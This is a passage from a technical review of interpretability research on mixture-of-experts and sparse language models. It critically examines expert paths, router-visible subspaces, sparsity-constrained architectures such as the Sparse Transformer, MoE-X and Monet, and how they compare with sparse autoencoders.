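There is still some tension between the two accounts. Under the interference argument, unrelated topics can share an expert because they seldom occur together, but they could share a neuron for the same reason. A neuron that measures u + v would respond to both injuries and diodes, and would cause little interference if no token involved both. If experts use their neurons this way, the neurons are polysemantic, and the probes failed to detect this because a test on scientific papers or parts of speech contains few tokens from an expert's other topics.

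Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would decide between these possibilities, though the probe results and trigger lists it needs already exist. For OLMoE, one could take the neurons that passed the probe at k = 1 and record their activations on every kind of token that RouterInterp lists for their expert. If a superscript neuron stays inactive on all the unrelated triggers, the expert is made of separate, interpretable neurons, and the router sends it unrelated kinds of tokens. If the neuron also fires on some of those triggers, it appeared to have a single meaning only because the test was narrow.

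## Sequences of experts across layers

When one expert handles tokens about both injuries and diodes, the next layer can resolve the ambiguity by sending tokens about each to different experts. A token's expert path is the sequence of experts it visits across layers. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, argue that this path is the natural unit of interpretability in mixture-of-experts models, rather than the single expert. They accept that single experts are polysemantic, as Lasy and colleagues also found, but argue that tokens on the same path share a meaning.

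A sequence of experts can have a single meaning even if the topics each expert handles are unrelated. Suppose a text covers 320 topics and each layer has 32 experts, each handling ten topics picked at random. Knowing a token's expert in one layer narrows its topic to ten, the correct one and nine others. On average, only about 0.25 of those nine (9 × 9/319) also share the token's expert in the next layer, and almost none remain after a third. This works only if the layers group topics differently and each layer always sends a given topic to the same expert.

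### The part of the vector that a router can read

To find out what drives each choice, Ye and colleagues split the residual stream into two parts. The router computes its scores as s = Rh, where h is the token's vector and R has one row per expert. Any part of h at right angles to all the rows adds nothing to any score. The singular value decomposition R = UΣVᵀ gives a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of V with non-zero singular values, that span the rows. Projecting h onto these directions gives the router-visible part, and the remainder is the router-blind part:

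h(visible) = VVᵀh, h(blind) = h − VVᵀh

Suppose a router reads two-dimensional vectors and has two experts, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Both rows lie on one line, so V has the single column (0.6, 0.8). For a token with h = (2, 1), the match with this column is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The visible part is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the blind part is (0.8, −0.6). The experts score 2 and −2, so the router picks the first. Making the blind part ten times larger changes the vector to (9.2, −4.4) but leaves the scores at 2 and −2.

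The split is exact and requires no training, but the visible part can include directions that never affect the choice of experts. For example, if the router's rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both coordinates are in the visible part, but changing the first moves both scores by the same amount. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) remove this shared component by subtracting the average row from every row before the decomposition.

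The visible part can't have more dimensions than there are experts, so it is a small share of the vector in all six models that Ye and colleagues studied:

| Model | MoE layers | Dimensions of h | Experts per layer | Largest possible visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 45 | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
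| Granite-4-Tiny | 40 | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |

Using about two million tokens of web text, they trained probes on each part to predict the router's top-ranked expert in the current layer and in the next.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy, current layer | Accuracy, next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | about 65–75% |

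The visible part determines the scores, so the 99% mainly confirms that the split works. The visible part also carries a fair amount of information about the next layer's choice. Ye and colleagues describe the 35% as almost no information, but if a model used its experts equally, guessing would be right only 1–3% of the time.

They think the blind part succeeds because experts transform it to prepare the next layer's routing signal. The probes don't test this, because they use the vector from before the current layer's experts run. Most of the next layer's choices were therefore predictable without anything those experts added. The blind part also has at least 94% of the dimensions in most of these models and nearly that in Qwen3, so if a new router read unrelated directions, most of them would lie there.

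The blind part holds most of the information about a token's language, identity and position, especially in the middle layers. Its size also complicates this finding, because a random slice of the vector as small as the visible part would probably hold little of this information too. Ye and colleagues conclude that routing in the middle of the network bypasses such surface features. However, Nuriyev and Kulp recovered most of the words in a text from GPT-OSS-20B's expert selections alone, so the selections from all layers together still contain a lot of information about which words are in the text.

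### Do the layers sort tokens differently?

Ye and colleagues found that the blind part changes little from one layer to the next, with cosine similarities settling between 0.75 and 0.90, while the visible part changes much more. They describe the routing signal as rotating, so each layer sorts tokens along a different axis. This would meet the requirement that layers group topics differently.

But cosine similarity can also be low when two layers represent the same information in different coordinates. Rotating a street map, for example, changes the coordinates of every corner but leaves the streets the same. Labzin and colleagues tested for this in four models, including a version of OLMoE. They rotated each layer's visible coordinates to match a common template as closely as possible, then fitted a single linear rule to predict the next layer's visible state from the current one.

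With aligned coordinates, this single rule explained 39% to 71% of the variance in the next layer's state, depending on the model, which was 79–90% of what separate rules for each layer explained. Without the alignment, the shared rule did poorly, and shuffling the tokens between layers removed nearly all of the benefit. So part of the rotation is only a change of coordinates. The aligned state still changes between layers, since assuming that it stays the same explained only 14% to 61% of the variance.

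Successive experts are therefore probably less independent than in the example with 320 topics. Each new layer still narrows down what a token could mean, but less than random grouping would.

### One token, several paths

In their best-known illustration, Ye and colleagues drew the paths of 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using only the top-ranked expert in each layer. Some colons came before a type in program code, as in "a: int". Others introduced a list, and the rest separated hours from minutes, as in "09:30". The paths formed three visibly different bundles, one for each use.

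Expert numbers are arbitrary, so a plot in numerical order would look tangled even if the paths were orderly. Ye and colleagues therefore reordered the experts in each layer to reduce line crossings. They calculated one order from all 500 paths and used it for all three drawings, so the differences between the bundles don't come from differences in expert order.

The example shows that the token alone doesn't determine the path, but it is less clear whether the colon's function does. Language models wrote the test sentences, and the three uses came from different kinds of text (code, formal prose, and schedules or logs). A router that responded only to the kind of text could also produce three bundles. Comparing type annotations with other uses of the colon in the same Python file would separate the effect of function from that of the kind of text.

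Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, also found that context affects the route. They had models solve problems many times and compared which experts were active when a model produced a fixed marker. At the marker that ends a Qwen model's response, fewer than 5% of the attempts with the most similar routing came from a different problem. At the marker that opens GPT-OSS's final answer, fewer than 1% came from a different reasoning-effort setting.

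These routes cover all layers and include the weights of all selected experts, so they contain more detail than the colon paths. They also suggest that a full route reflects more than a token's function, because the routes differed by problem even though the Qwen model was about to end its response in every case. Some of that difference may come from the preceding text, since Chen and colleagues recorded each route while the model was predicting the marker, and the token it was processing at that point could vary.

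Expert selection still depends on the token in the middle layers. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B write 851 versions of a sorting function in C. They compared the sets of eight experts selected at positions in programs that compiled to different machine instructions. In the first layer, the Jaccard similarity was 0.71 when the two positions had the same token and 0.10 when they had different ones. By layer 14, the gap had narrowed, with similarities of 0.49 for the same token and 0.22 for different tokens. The similarity for random sets was 0.016.

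Hayashi and colleagues conclude that context dominates in the middle layers. But even there, the similarity between two identical tokens was more than twice that between two different ones. All the programs also answered the same request, which probably raised the similarity between different tokens.

### Groups of tokens on one path

Ye and colleagues' main evidence on meaning comes from about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish web text, which they followed through layers 8 to 16 of GPT-OSS-20B. They grouped tokens that shared the same top-ranked expert at each of the nine layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, 海外 and 境外. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese term for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat, and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. Ye and colleagues report that thousands of other groups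 are similarly coherent.

They then tested whether this structure came from the visible part of the vector. At each of the nine layers, they used k-means to sort the tokens into 32 clusters, to match the 32 experts. They clustered the visible part, the blind part and the whole vector separately, and in each case grouped tokens that shared a cluster at every layer. From each of the three sets of groups, they sampled 100, discarded those that an automated scorer rated uninterpretable, and counted the distinct tokens among ten samples from each remaining group.

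| Vector used for clustering | Share of groups rated interpretable | Distinct tokens among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |
| Whole vector | at least 95% | 1.4 |

The groups were about equally interpretable in all three versions, but their contents differed. Groups from the blind part were mostly repetitions of one token, while groups from the visible part combined different tokens with a related meaning. This difference doesn't support the abstract's claim that clusters in the visible part are "substantially more monosemantic" than those in the whole vector, because ten copies of "overseas" have one meaning, just as a mixture of "overseas" and 海外 does. The visible part's advantage is that its groups are more abstract, which helps an investigator who wants one label to cover many words.

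The count of 4.3 may overstate that abstraction, because tokenizers usually treat "exhibition" and "Exhibition" as different tokens. Size could also explain some of the gap, since the visible part has at most 32 dimensions here and the blind part has at least 2,848. Any small slice of the vector might blur the differences between words and so produce more varied groups. Clustering a random 32-dimensional slice, or the 32 directions with the most variance, would test this.

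Labzin and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for a different purpose. In OLMoE, the directions with the most variance recovered 67% of the selected experts, while the same number of visible directions recovered nearly all of them. So the visible directions hold information specific to routing, but the comparison doesn't show whether they group words by meaning better than the highest-variance directions do.

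The 95% also applies to k-means clusters of vectors, not to the router's actual paths. Ye and colleagues used clusters so they could compare all three versions, since the blind part has no experts to follow. But they didn't report automated scores for actual paths or single experts, so the evidence that paths are easier to interpret than experts consists mainly of selected examples.

Using only the top-ranked expert also hides differences. GPT-OSS-20B selects four experts per layer, so two tokens on the same displayed path might share only one of the four at every layer, which is a Jaccard similarity of 1/7, or about 0.14.

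The top expert in each layer may be enough to predict coarse properties of a token. In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) trained a small network to predict a token's part of speech from its path in six models. Accuracy was 72–88% with only the top expert in each layer and 75–89% with all selected experts. Always choosing a word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time, so the paths were no more informative than the word itself. The same words could appear in both the training and test data, so the network may have learned to recognise particular words by their paths.

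### How many tokens share a path

With 32 experts and nine layers, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible top-expert paths. If ten million tokens were assigned to these paths uniformly at random, we would expect only one or two pairs of tokens to share a path. Thousands of coherent groups are therefore strong evidence that routing is far from random.

The groups could still cover very little of the text. For example, 5,000 groups of 20 tokens each would contain 100,000 tokens, or 1% of the ten million. Ye and colleagues don't report how many tokens were on shared paths, so their examples might describe most of the text or only a small, unusually regular part of it.

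Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, recorded the top-ranked expert in every layer of a smaller model, which has 0.9 billion parameters, 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. They found 6,263,708 different paths among 7.18 million tokens. These counts imply that at most 26% of the tokens shared a complete path with any other token. Sharing would be most widespread if no path had more than two tokens, in which case about 0.92 million paths would have two tokens each and 5.35 million would have one.

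Gu and colleagues say that tokens concentrate in a small fraction of the possible paths. This would be true however the model routed them, because there are about 10²⁹ possible paths and seven million tokens can occupy at most seven million. A better test would compare the number of shared paths with the number expected if the model used each expert equally often but chose independently in each layer.

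The limit of 26% doesn't carry over directly to GPT-OSS-20B, because nine-layer paths are more likely to match than 24-layer ones. But it does suggest that exact matches over a whole network are a poor basis for labels. If near-ties between experts changed the top choice in 5% of cases at each layer, for reasons unrelated to meaning, a token would have a 63% chance of keeping its usual path over nine layers, 29% over 24 layers, and 9% over 48 layers. Many of the six million paths could therefore be slight variations on far fewer common ones. Consistent with this, a model that Gu and colleagues restricted to 500 paths performed about as well as an unrestricted one.

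Grouping similar paths would cover more text. But the investigator would then have to decide how similar paths must be to share a group, and the groups would no longer come directly from the router's choices.

### Making layers share a router

Gu and colleagues also tried to concentrate the paths by changing the architecture. An ordinary MoE model has a separate router in each layer, but in their design, PathMoE, each block of four consecutive layers shares one router matrix. A token can still be routed differently in each layer of a block, because each layer changes the token's vector. But the changes are usually small, so neighbouring layers tend to route the token to corresponding experts.

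Since expert 3 in one layer has no special connection to expert 3 in the next, they first matched experts in adjacent layers that tended to process the same tokens. They could then measure how often a token's top expert in one layer was matched to its top expert in the next. The table compares the two designs. I calculated its second row from the number of tokens and paths.

| | Ordinary routers | Shared routers |
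|---|---|---|
| Different paths among 7.18 million tokens | 6.26 million | 5.11 million |
| Largest possible share of tokens on a shared path | 26% | 58% |
| Path entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| Agreement between consecutive layers | 62% | 85.6% |

Path entropy measures how widely tokens are spread over paths. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2ᴴ equally common paths, so the drop of about one bit roughly halves the effective number of paths, from 4.8 million to 2.3 million. Both entropies depend on the sample size. If each of the 7.18 million tokens had its own path, the entropy would be 22.78 bits, only slightly above the result for ordinary routers. With more text, both entropies would probably rise, and the gap between them could change.

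The 62% agreement with ordinary routers is more surprising. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues argue that the choices of separately trained routers should be nearly independent. With 16 equally used experts, independent choices would agree about 6% of the time. The measured agreement fits Labzin and colleagues' finding that successive routers partly use the same information.

This is in tension with Ye and colleagues' explanation of monosemantic paths, which is that a path acquires a precise meaning because each layer sorts tokens differently. PathMoE makes neighbouring layers sort tokens more alike, so more tokens share a path, but each additional layer adds less information about them. Its paths may cover more text and have broader meanings.

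The specialisations that Gu and colleagues describe are fairly broad. Some paths mostly carried punctuation, while others carried people's names, verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained", expressions of time, or function words. Paths specialised with both kinds of router, though the tokens on each path were more concentrated with shared routers. Gu and colleagues assigned tokens to these categories using word lists and spelling patterns, so their results show that paths group similar words, but not that paths distinguish different uses of the same word, which the colon example is meant to show.

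With shared routers, perplexity fell from 12.91 to 12.29 (lower is better). In a larger model with 16 billion parameters, average accuracy over 12 tests rose from 48.4% to 50.3%.

Even a readable path doesn't show why one choice followed another. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, address this by giving the routers a separate running vector that the experts can't read. Each layer adds an update to it, and later routers use the accumulated vector along with the ordinary residual stream. Because the vector is a sum of updates, its effect on any later choice splits exactly into contributions from earlier layers. If the vector favours expert A over expert B by 0.6, for instance, 0.4 might come from layer 2, −0.1 from layer 5 and 0.3 from layer 9.

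The routers in their two small model families relied heavily on this vector. Removing its contribution to the scores changed the selected pair of experts in 88% of cases in one family and 70% in the other. But the record covers only the added vector's part in each choice and leaves out the ordinary residual stream, which also affects the scores. Javat and Kazakov say that the record isn't a complete causal explanation of routing.

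## Models trained to have readable active units

Giving the routers a separate running vector makes routes easier to audit but doesn't change the neurons inside each expert. Other researchers change the units themselves, by limiting how many neurons can be active or by splitting a layer into far more experts than usual. They then check whether the units have become easier to describe and how much accuracy the models lose. Because these models have to be trained from scratch, they are small, with roughly 20 million to 4 billion parameters.

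### Limiting the number of active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues made the most controlled comparison, and also compressed a sparse layer into a dense one to study superposition. They trained their Sparse Transformer, which has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, on 4.9 billion tokens of short children's stories. Its feed-forward layers use top-k activation after a ReLU.

They trained 35 models with different widths and values of k, including models with no limit, all with the same random seed and order of training data. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which 8 are active per token.

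To measure readability, they calculated an automated interpretability score for 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model. For each neuron, a language model sorted 20 passages, half of which activated the neuron, into those that did and those that didn't. The score is the share it sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
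| Dense, narrow | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The last two models have the same number of parameters, so extra capacity can't explain the gap of 0.20 between them. Making the dense layer 32 times wider raised the score by only half that amount.

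The limit's effect on the neurons is less clear. A neuron in the sparse model fires on one token in 1,024 on average, because the top-8 rule removes weaker activations. If weak activations are the hardest to describe, removing them would raise the score even when the neurons had learned the same things as those in the dense model. Korznikov and colleagues mention this problem with an earlier design, in which reduced activations could hide polysemantic neurons. One could test for it by zeroing all but the strongest 0.1% of each dense neuron's activations and scoring the dense model again.

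They also tested whether a few neurons could account for a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. They searched for a small set of neurons that would preserve this probability with all other feed-forward neurons set to zero. Eleven neurons preserved 95% of it, and zeroing only those eleven reduced it to a fifth. Some of the eleven respond to single words such as "something", one represents hunger, and others promote "eat" directly. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12.

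That is much shorter than the full record, since a ten-token prompt can involve 400 activations across five layers. However, attention still ran in full, and the model's predictions on the further prompts all had at least 80% probability. The main results also include no equivalent count for a dense model, so they don't show that sparsity made the explanation shorter.

The cost is a much wider layer. Korznikov and colleagues fitted the loss of their models with a formula, where M is the number of neurons divided by 256:

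loss ≈ 1.70 · M^(−0.038) · k^(−0.015)

By this formula, reducing k from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss, an increase they describe as moderate. Matching a dense model requires a larger increase, from 1,024 neurons per layer in the dense model to 8,192 in the sparse one. The sparse layer must also compute all 8,192 activations before picking the top eight, so it saves computation only in the second multiplication.

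Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied a similar limit to the hidden state that each layer passes to the next. All layers except the last two keep only 64 entries of the hidden state, and the limit takes effect gradually over the first fifth of training. The models, trained on 20 billion tokens of web text, have 8 to 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 or 2,048 entries, which suggests at most about a billion parameters.

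An advantage of this design is that an entry can keep its meaning from layer to layer. Early in training, entry 894 of one model responded to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. When the researchers increased this entry, the model continued "Once upon a time" with text about a power plant and a challenging project. Increasing an entry for numbers produced an ungrammatical string of number words. The researchers chose these entries because they looked specialised, so the examples don't show how many entries have such clear effects.

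As a broader measure, they calculated each entry's token entropy, which is how widely its activity is spread over the vocabulary. It is zero if an entry responds to a single token. In the 24-layer models, token entropy was 6 to 7 with the limit. Without the limit, it was above 9 in the first layers and 8 to 9 near the output. In the sparse models, it rose sharply in the last two layers, which have no limit. But an entry with narrow activity doesn't necessarily have a clear meaning, and zeroing over 90% of a vector could by itself narrow the activity of its entries. Applying the top-64 rule to an ordinary model after training would show how much of the difference comes from zeroing alone.

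Their second measure, semantic entropy, is meant to show whether an entry's preferred tokens have related meanings. It measures how much the similarities between pairs of tokens vary, and lower scores are supposed to be better. The sparse models scored 3.0 to 3.7 and the ordinary ones 4.3 to 4.4. But the score doesn't depend on whether the similarities are high or low, so three synonyms with pairwise similarities of 0.9 get the same score as three unrelated words with pairwise similarities of 0.1.

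The loss in performance was large. The table compares the biggest pair of models, with 24 layers and 2,048 entries.

| Test | Ordinary | Top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 64.1% | 32.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 37.5% | 27.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 38.8% | 35.1% |
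| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 25.4% | 27.8% |

On ARC-Easy, the difference in accuracy is 31 points and the sparse model scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences in accuracy as just a few points. An ordinary model of the same width with only eight layers reached a perplexity of 11.22, better than the sparse model with 24 layers.

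### Units that happen to be sparse

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether the units that are rarely active in an ordinary network are easier for people to understand than the rest. They took 767 units from nine image models, showed participants the images that activated each unit most and least, and asked which of two new images activated it more strongly. Over 1,900 people took part, and their accuracy was about 80% for all nine models, compared with 50% for guessing.

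In a side analysis, Zimmermann and colleagues compared these scores with how sparsely each unit was active and found no meaningful relation. But the test used only images that produced extreme activations. When they repeated it on two of the models with less extreme images, such as those at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy dropped sharply. The main scores are therefore weak evidence of how well people understand a unit's ordinary activity, which might be easier to understand in rarely active units.

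Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with an automatic measure. They took the five images that activated a unit most and calculated how similar the images looked. To validate the underlying similarity measure, they used it to predict the human participants' choices. It predicted them moderately well for early layers, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the automatic measure, directions found with k-means clustering were more interpretable than single neurons in a layer of 256 neurons.

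This suggests one reason sparseness didn't predict readability. If a feature is spread over several neurons, how often one of them fires is a poor guide to how clear the feature is. The result doesn't conflict with the Sparse Transformer results, because there the limit applied throughout training and could change which features the neurons learned.

### Sparse neurons inside sparse experts

A mixture-of-experts model limits the number of active experts, which need not limit the number of active neurons very much. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show this by rewriting an MoE layer as one wide layer. Let zⱼ be the hidden activations of expert j, Vⱼ its output matrix and gⱼ its router weight. Then

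y = Σ gⱼVⱼzⱼ = [V₁ … V_E] · [g₁z₁ ; … ; g_E z_E]

The second bracket stacks all the experts' neurons into one long vector, with zeros for every expert the router didn't select. In the chess models, eight experts with 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons. The router selects two experts, so up to 4,096 neurons can be active. On average, 4,091 of these were non-zero with the smooth GELU function and 166 with ReLU.

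Their design, MoE-X, combines ReLU experts with a router that favours experts with few active neurons. Counting those neurons exactly would require running every expert, so the router estimates the number. It treats each expert's input weights as random draws from normal distributions. It uses the means and variances of those distributions to calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values that the expert's neurons would receive for the current token. An expert with D ReLU neurons should then have about D · Φ(μ/σ) active ones, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

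For example, suppose two experts each have 2,048 neurons, and μ/σ is −1 for the first and 0 for the second. The estimates are then about 325 and 1,024 active neurons, so the router scores the first expert higher. In tests, these scores closely tracked the true counts. However, an expert with no active neurons would rank highest and contribute nothing to the output. Training therefore has to ensure that the selected expert is relevant to the token, because the rule doesn't.

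Chess is useful for testing readability because each board position gives a known list of facts that a model should represent. Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models on the written moves of 16 million games and examined the sixth layer. For each fact, they found the neuron that detects it best. The coverage score is the average F1 of these neurons. The reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

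| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE with ReLU experts | not given | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Almost all the improvement in coverage comes from switching to an ordinary MoE. ReLU experts account for most of the further gain in reconstruction, and the new router adds little. ReLU made the dense model slightly worse on both measures, so having fewer active neurons doesn't guarantee better scores. Yang and colleagues argue that a layer must be both wide and sparse, which could explain why ReLU helped only in the wider MoE layers.

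The dense models have 4,096 neurons per layer, as many as the MoE models run per token but only a quarter of the MoE models' total. Coverage uses the best neuron for each fact, so the MoE models have more candidates, as they did in the probing study by Herbst and colleagues. In a preliminary experiment by Yang and colleagues, a dense layer with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than any model in the table. Unless the two experiments used different settings, widening a dense layer would raise coverage more than adding experts.

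On a collection of web pages, the small version of MoE-X predicted text worse than a standard MoE (6% higher perplexity), while the medium version predicted it better (4% lower). Both versions predicted ordinary text better than the dense GPT-2 baselines, but they also used more parameters per token (180 million against 124 million for the small version).

### Very many experts

A different approach is to make experts so small and numerous that each one could have a single meaning. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) tested this in image classifiers by removing one expert at a time and measuring the share of accuracy lost on each class. Removing an expert with a single role would eliminate all accuracy on one class and leave the others unchanged. As the number of experts grew, the losses were concentrated in fewer classes, which gives the idea some support.

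In a language model, storing very many separate experts takes too much memory. With a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, a million experts of one neuron each would need 4.3 billion parameters in every layer. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, solve this by building experts from halves. Each layer stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and any input half can combine with any output half, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. In one version of the design, expert (i, j) computes

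Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼσ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

The router assigns weights to the input halves and output halves separately, then multiplies them to get each expert's weight. If input half 3 has a weight of 0.6 and output half 7 has a weight of 0.5, expert (3, 7) has a weight of 0.3. A second version splits each expert so that each half contains some of its neurons and produces part of its output.

The experts are therefore far from independent. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each input half has 16 neurons, so all 262,144 experts in a layer share 8,192 neurons. The router also can't select arbitrary combinations of experts. If it selects input halves 3 and 5 and output halves 7 and 9, all four input-output pairs are active. The implementation computes every half for every token, so this sparsity saves no computation.

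Park and colleagues trained Monet models of up to 4.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, along with dense LLaMA-style models of similar size. The largest dense model averaged 52.0% over eight benchmarks, slightly more than the largest Monet models, which averaged 51.1% and 50.3%.

Park and colleagues give only examples as evidence that the experts are readable, and acknowledge that they have not measured readability quantitatively. One expert responds to chemical compounds and another to US states. "Bay" activates one expert in "Bay Area" and a different one in "Bayesian". Some examples are less convincing. An expert listed under biology responds mostly to the letters "tort", in "tortoiseshell", "tortilla" and "tortured".

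Yang and colleagues tested two versions of Monet on chess, and both scored below the dense GELU model, with coverage of 0.312 and 0.283. They suspect that the linked router scores prevent the experts from working independently. But they tested hidden neurons, while Park and colleagues make their claim about experts. Hundreds of Monet experts share each neuron, so a neuron could serve several purposes even if each expert served only one.

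### Removing knowledge from Monet

If experts hold separate pieces of knowledge, removing the experts for one subject should hurt the model's performance on that subject but not on the others. Park and colleagues assigned an expert to a subject if the router chose it at least twice as often for that subject as for any other. They removed each subject's experts in turn and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The table shows the published changes, averaged over the 14 removals, in percentage points.

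| Model | Units removed | Target subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | About 2% of experts | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE | Most active expert for the subject | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Dense LLaMA-style, 1.3 billion parameters | About 6% of neurons | −2.2 | −1.1 |

The damage in Monet was much more specific, but the comparison is uneven. No OLMoE expert met the two-to-one rule, so the researchers had to choose its experts differently. They also suppressed a larger share of units in the dense model. OLMoE performed better to begin with, so its performance could fall further.

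Most of Monet's knowledge also survived. Its accuracy in biology fell from 40.5% to 35.8%, losing less than a third of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. For history, the researchers removed more than 118,000 experts across the model, and accuracy fell by only two points. Some of the other changes involve few questions. For example, the 4.1-point drop in engineering was six questions out of 145.

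Removing experts had a much stronger effect on programming languages. In a Monet model trained on code, removing the Python experts cut the share of Python problems solved within 100 attempts from 31.6% to 1.1%, while the other five languages lost 1.1 points on average. The results for Lua and PHP were similar, but removing the JavaScript experts lowered the JavaScript score only from 30.4% to 21.3%, even though JavaScript had the most experts to remove. In the published samples, the model without Python experts completed Python functions with shell commands or C-like code, which suggests that the removal reduced its tendency to write Python more than its ability to solve the problems.

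Park and colleagues also removed experts whose use correlated with toxic text. They gave the model prompts likely to provoke such text and generated 25 continuations of each. Before the removal, at least one continuation was toxic for 93% of the prompts. Removing 4.1% of the experts reduced this to 77% without lowering average benchmark accuracy. Removing 14.4% reduced it to 56% and lowered accuracy by about one point. One of the experts they identified as toxic responds to words such as "diseases" and "cancers", so the method also picks up experts for topics that merely correlate with toxicity.

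### Separating sparsity from everything else

The four designs make different things sparse, and their baselines differ in other ways too.

| Design | What is sparse | Active per token and layer | Main differences from the dense baseline, apart from sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | Feed-forward neurons | 8 of 8,192 | None at equal width; more parameters at equal loss |
| TopK language models | Entries of the hidden state | 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 | Much worse predictions |
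| MoE-X (chess) | Experts and their neurons | 2 of 8 experts; about 166 of 16,384 neurons | Four times as many neurons |
| Monet | Pairs of half-experts and their neurons | Varies | Activation function; rule for choosing units to remove |

Only the Sparse Transformer comparison changes the sparsity of neurons while keeping width, parameter count and training data fixed. But the dense model of equal width predicts better, so readability and predictive quality change together. The comparison also uses only one random seed, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. In MoE-X, switching from GELU to ReLU experts keeps the width and number of experts fixed, but it improved only one of the two readability scores. MoE-X and its dense baseline may also differ in training, because the researchers started MoE-X from the weights of a dense model.

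None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the router. That would require comparing MoE-X with a dense layer that has 16,384 neurons and a top-166 rule and is trained on the same data. Both layers would have the same width and about the same number of active neurons, but MoE-X would have to draw its active neurons from two experts. If the dense layer scored as well, the readability would come from sparse neurons, and routing would mainly reduce the compute needed to get them. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) also combines sparse routing with a search for readable neurons.

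The Sparse Transformer was trained on children's stories, which limits how far its result generalises. These stories have a small vocabulary and simple plots, and Korznikov and colleagues say that the model's neurons mostly represent surface patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions. With relatively few features to represent, 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough for many features to have their own neuron. A model of general text has far more features to represent, and if they outnumber its neurons, limiting it to eight active neurons could force it to omit or combine features.

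## Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Training a readable model from scratch is expensive, and most of the models that people want to understand already exist. Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of these existing models, and methods such as RouterInterp use SAE features to explain routing. Whether built-in sparsity is worth the expense therefore depends partly on how well SAEs work.

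### Choosing a computation and re-describing its result

A router selects which experts run, while an SAE re-describes a vector that the model has already computed. A zero in the SAE's code therefore means only that the SAE rebuilt the vector without that entry. The model's computation is the same whether or not the entry is zero.

A full account of the selected experts covers all of an MoE layer's output. But an SAE's reconstruction x̂ differs from the real vector x, and none of the SAE's entries describes the difference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs that explained about 85% of the variance in a model's activations. The other 15% may contain something that matters for a prediction.

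An SAE, however, can have as many entries as the investigator is willing to train. The table compares the units available in Qwen3-30B-A3B with those in an SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a dense model.

| | Experts | Neurons inside experts | SAE entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 128 | about 98,000 | 73,728 |
| Extra training on a finished model | none | none | about 12 GPU-hours per SAE |
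| Reconstruction error | none | none | about 15% of variance |
| Part of the model's own computation | yes | yes | no |

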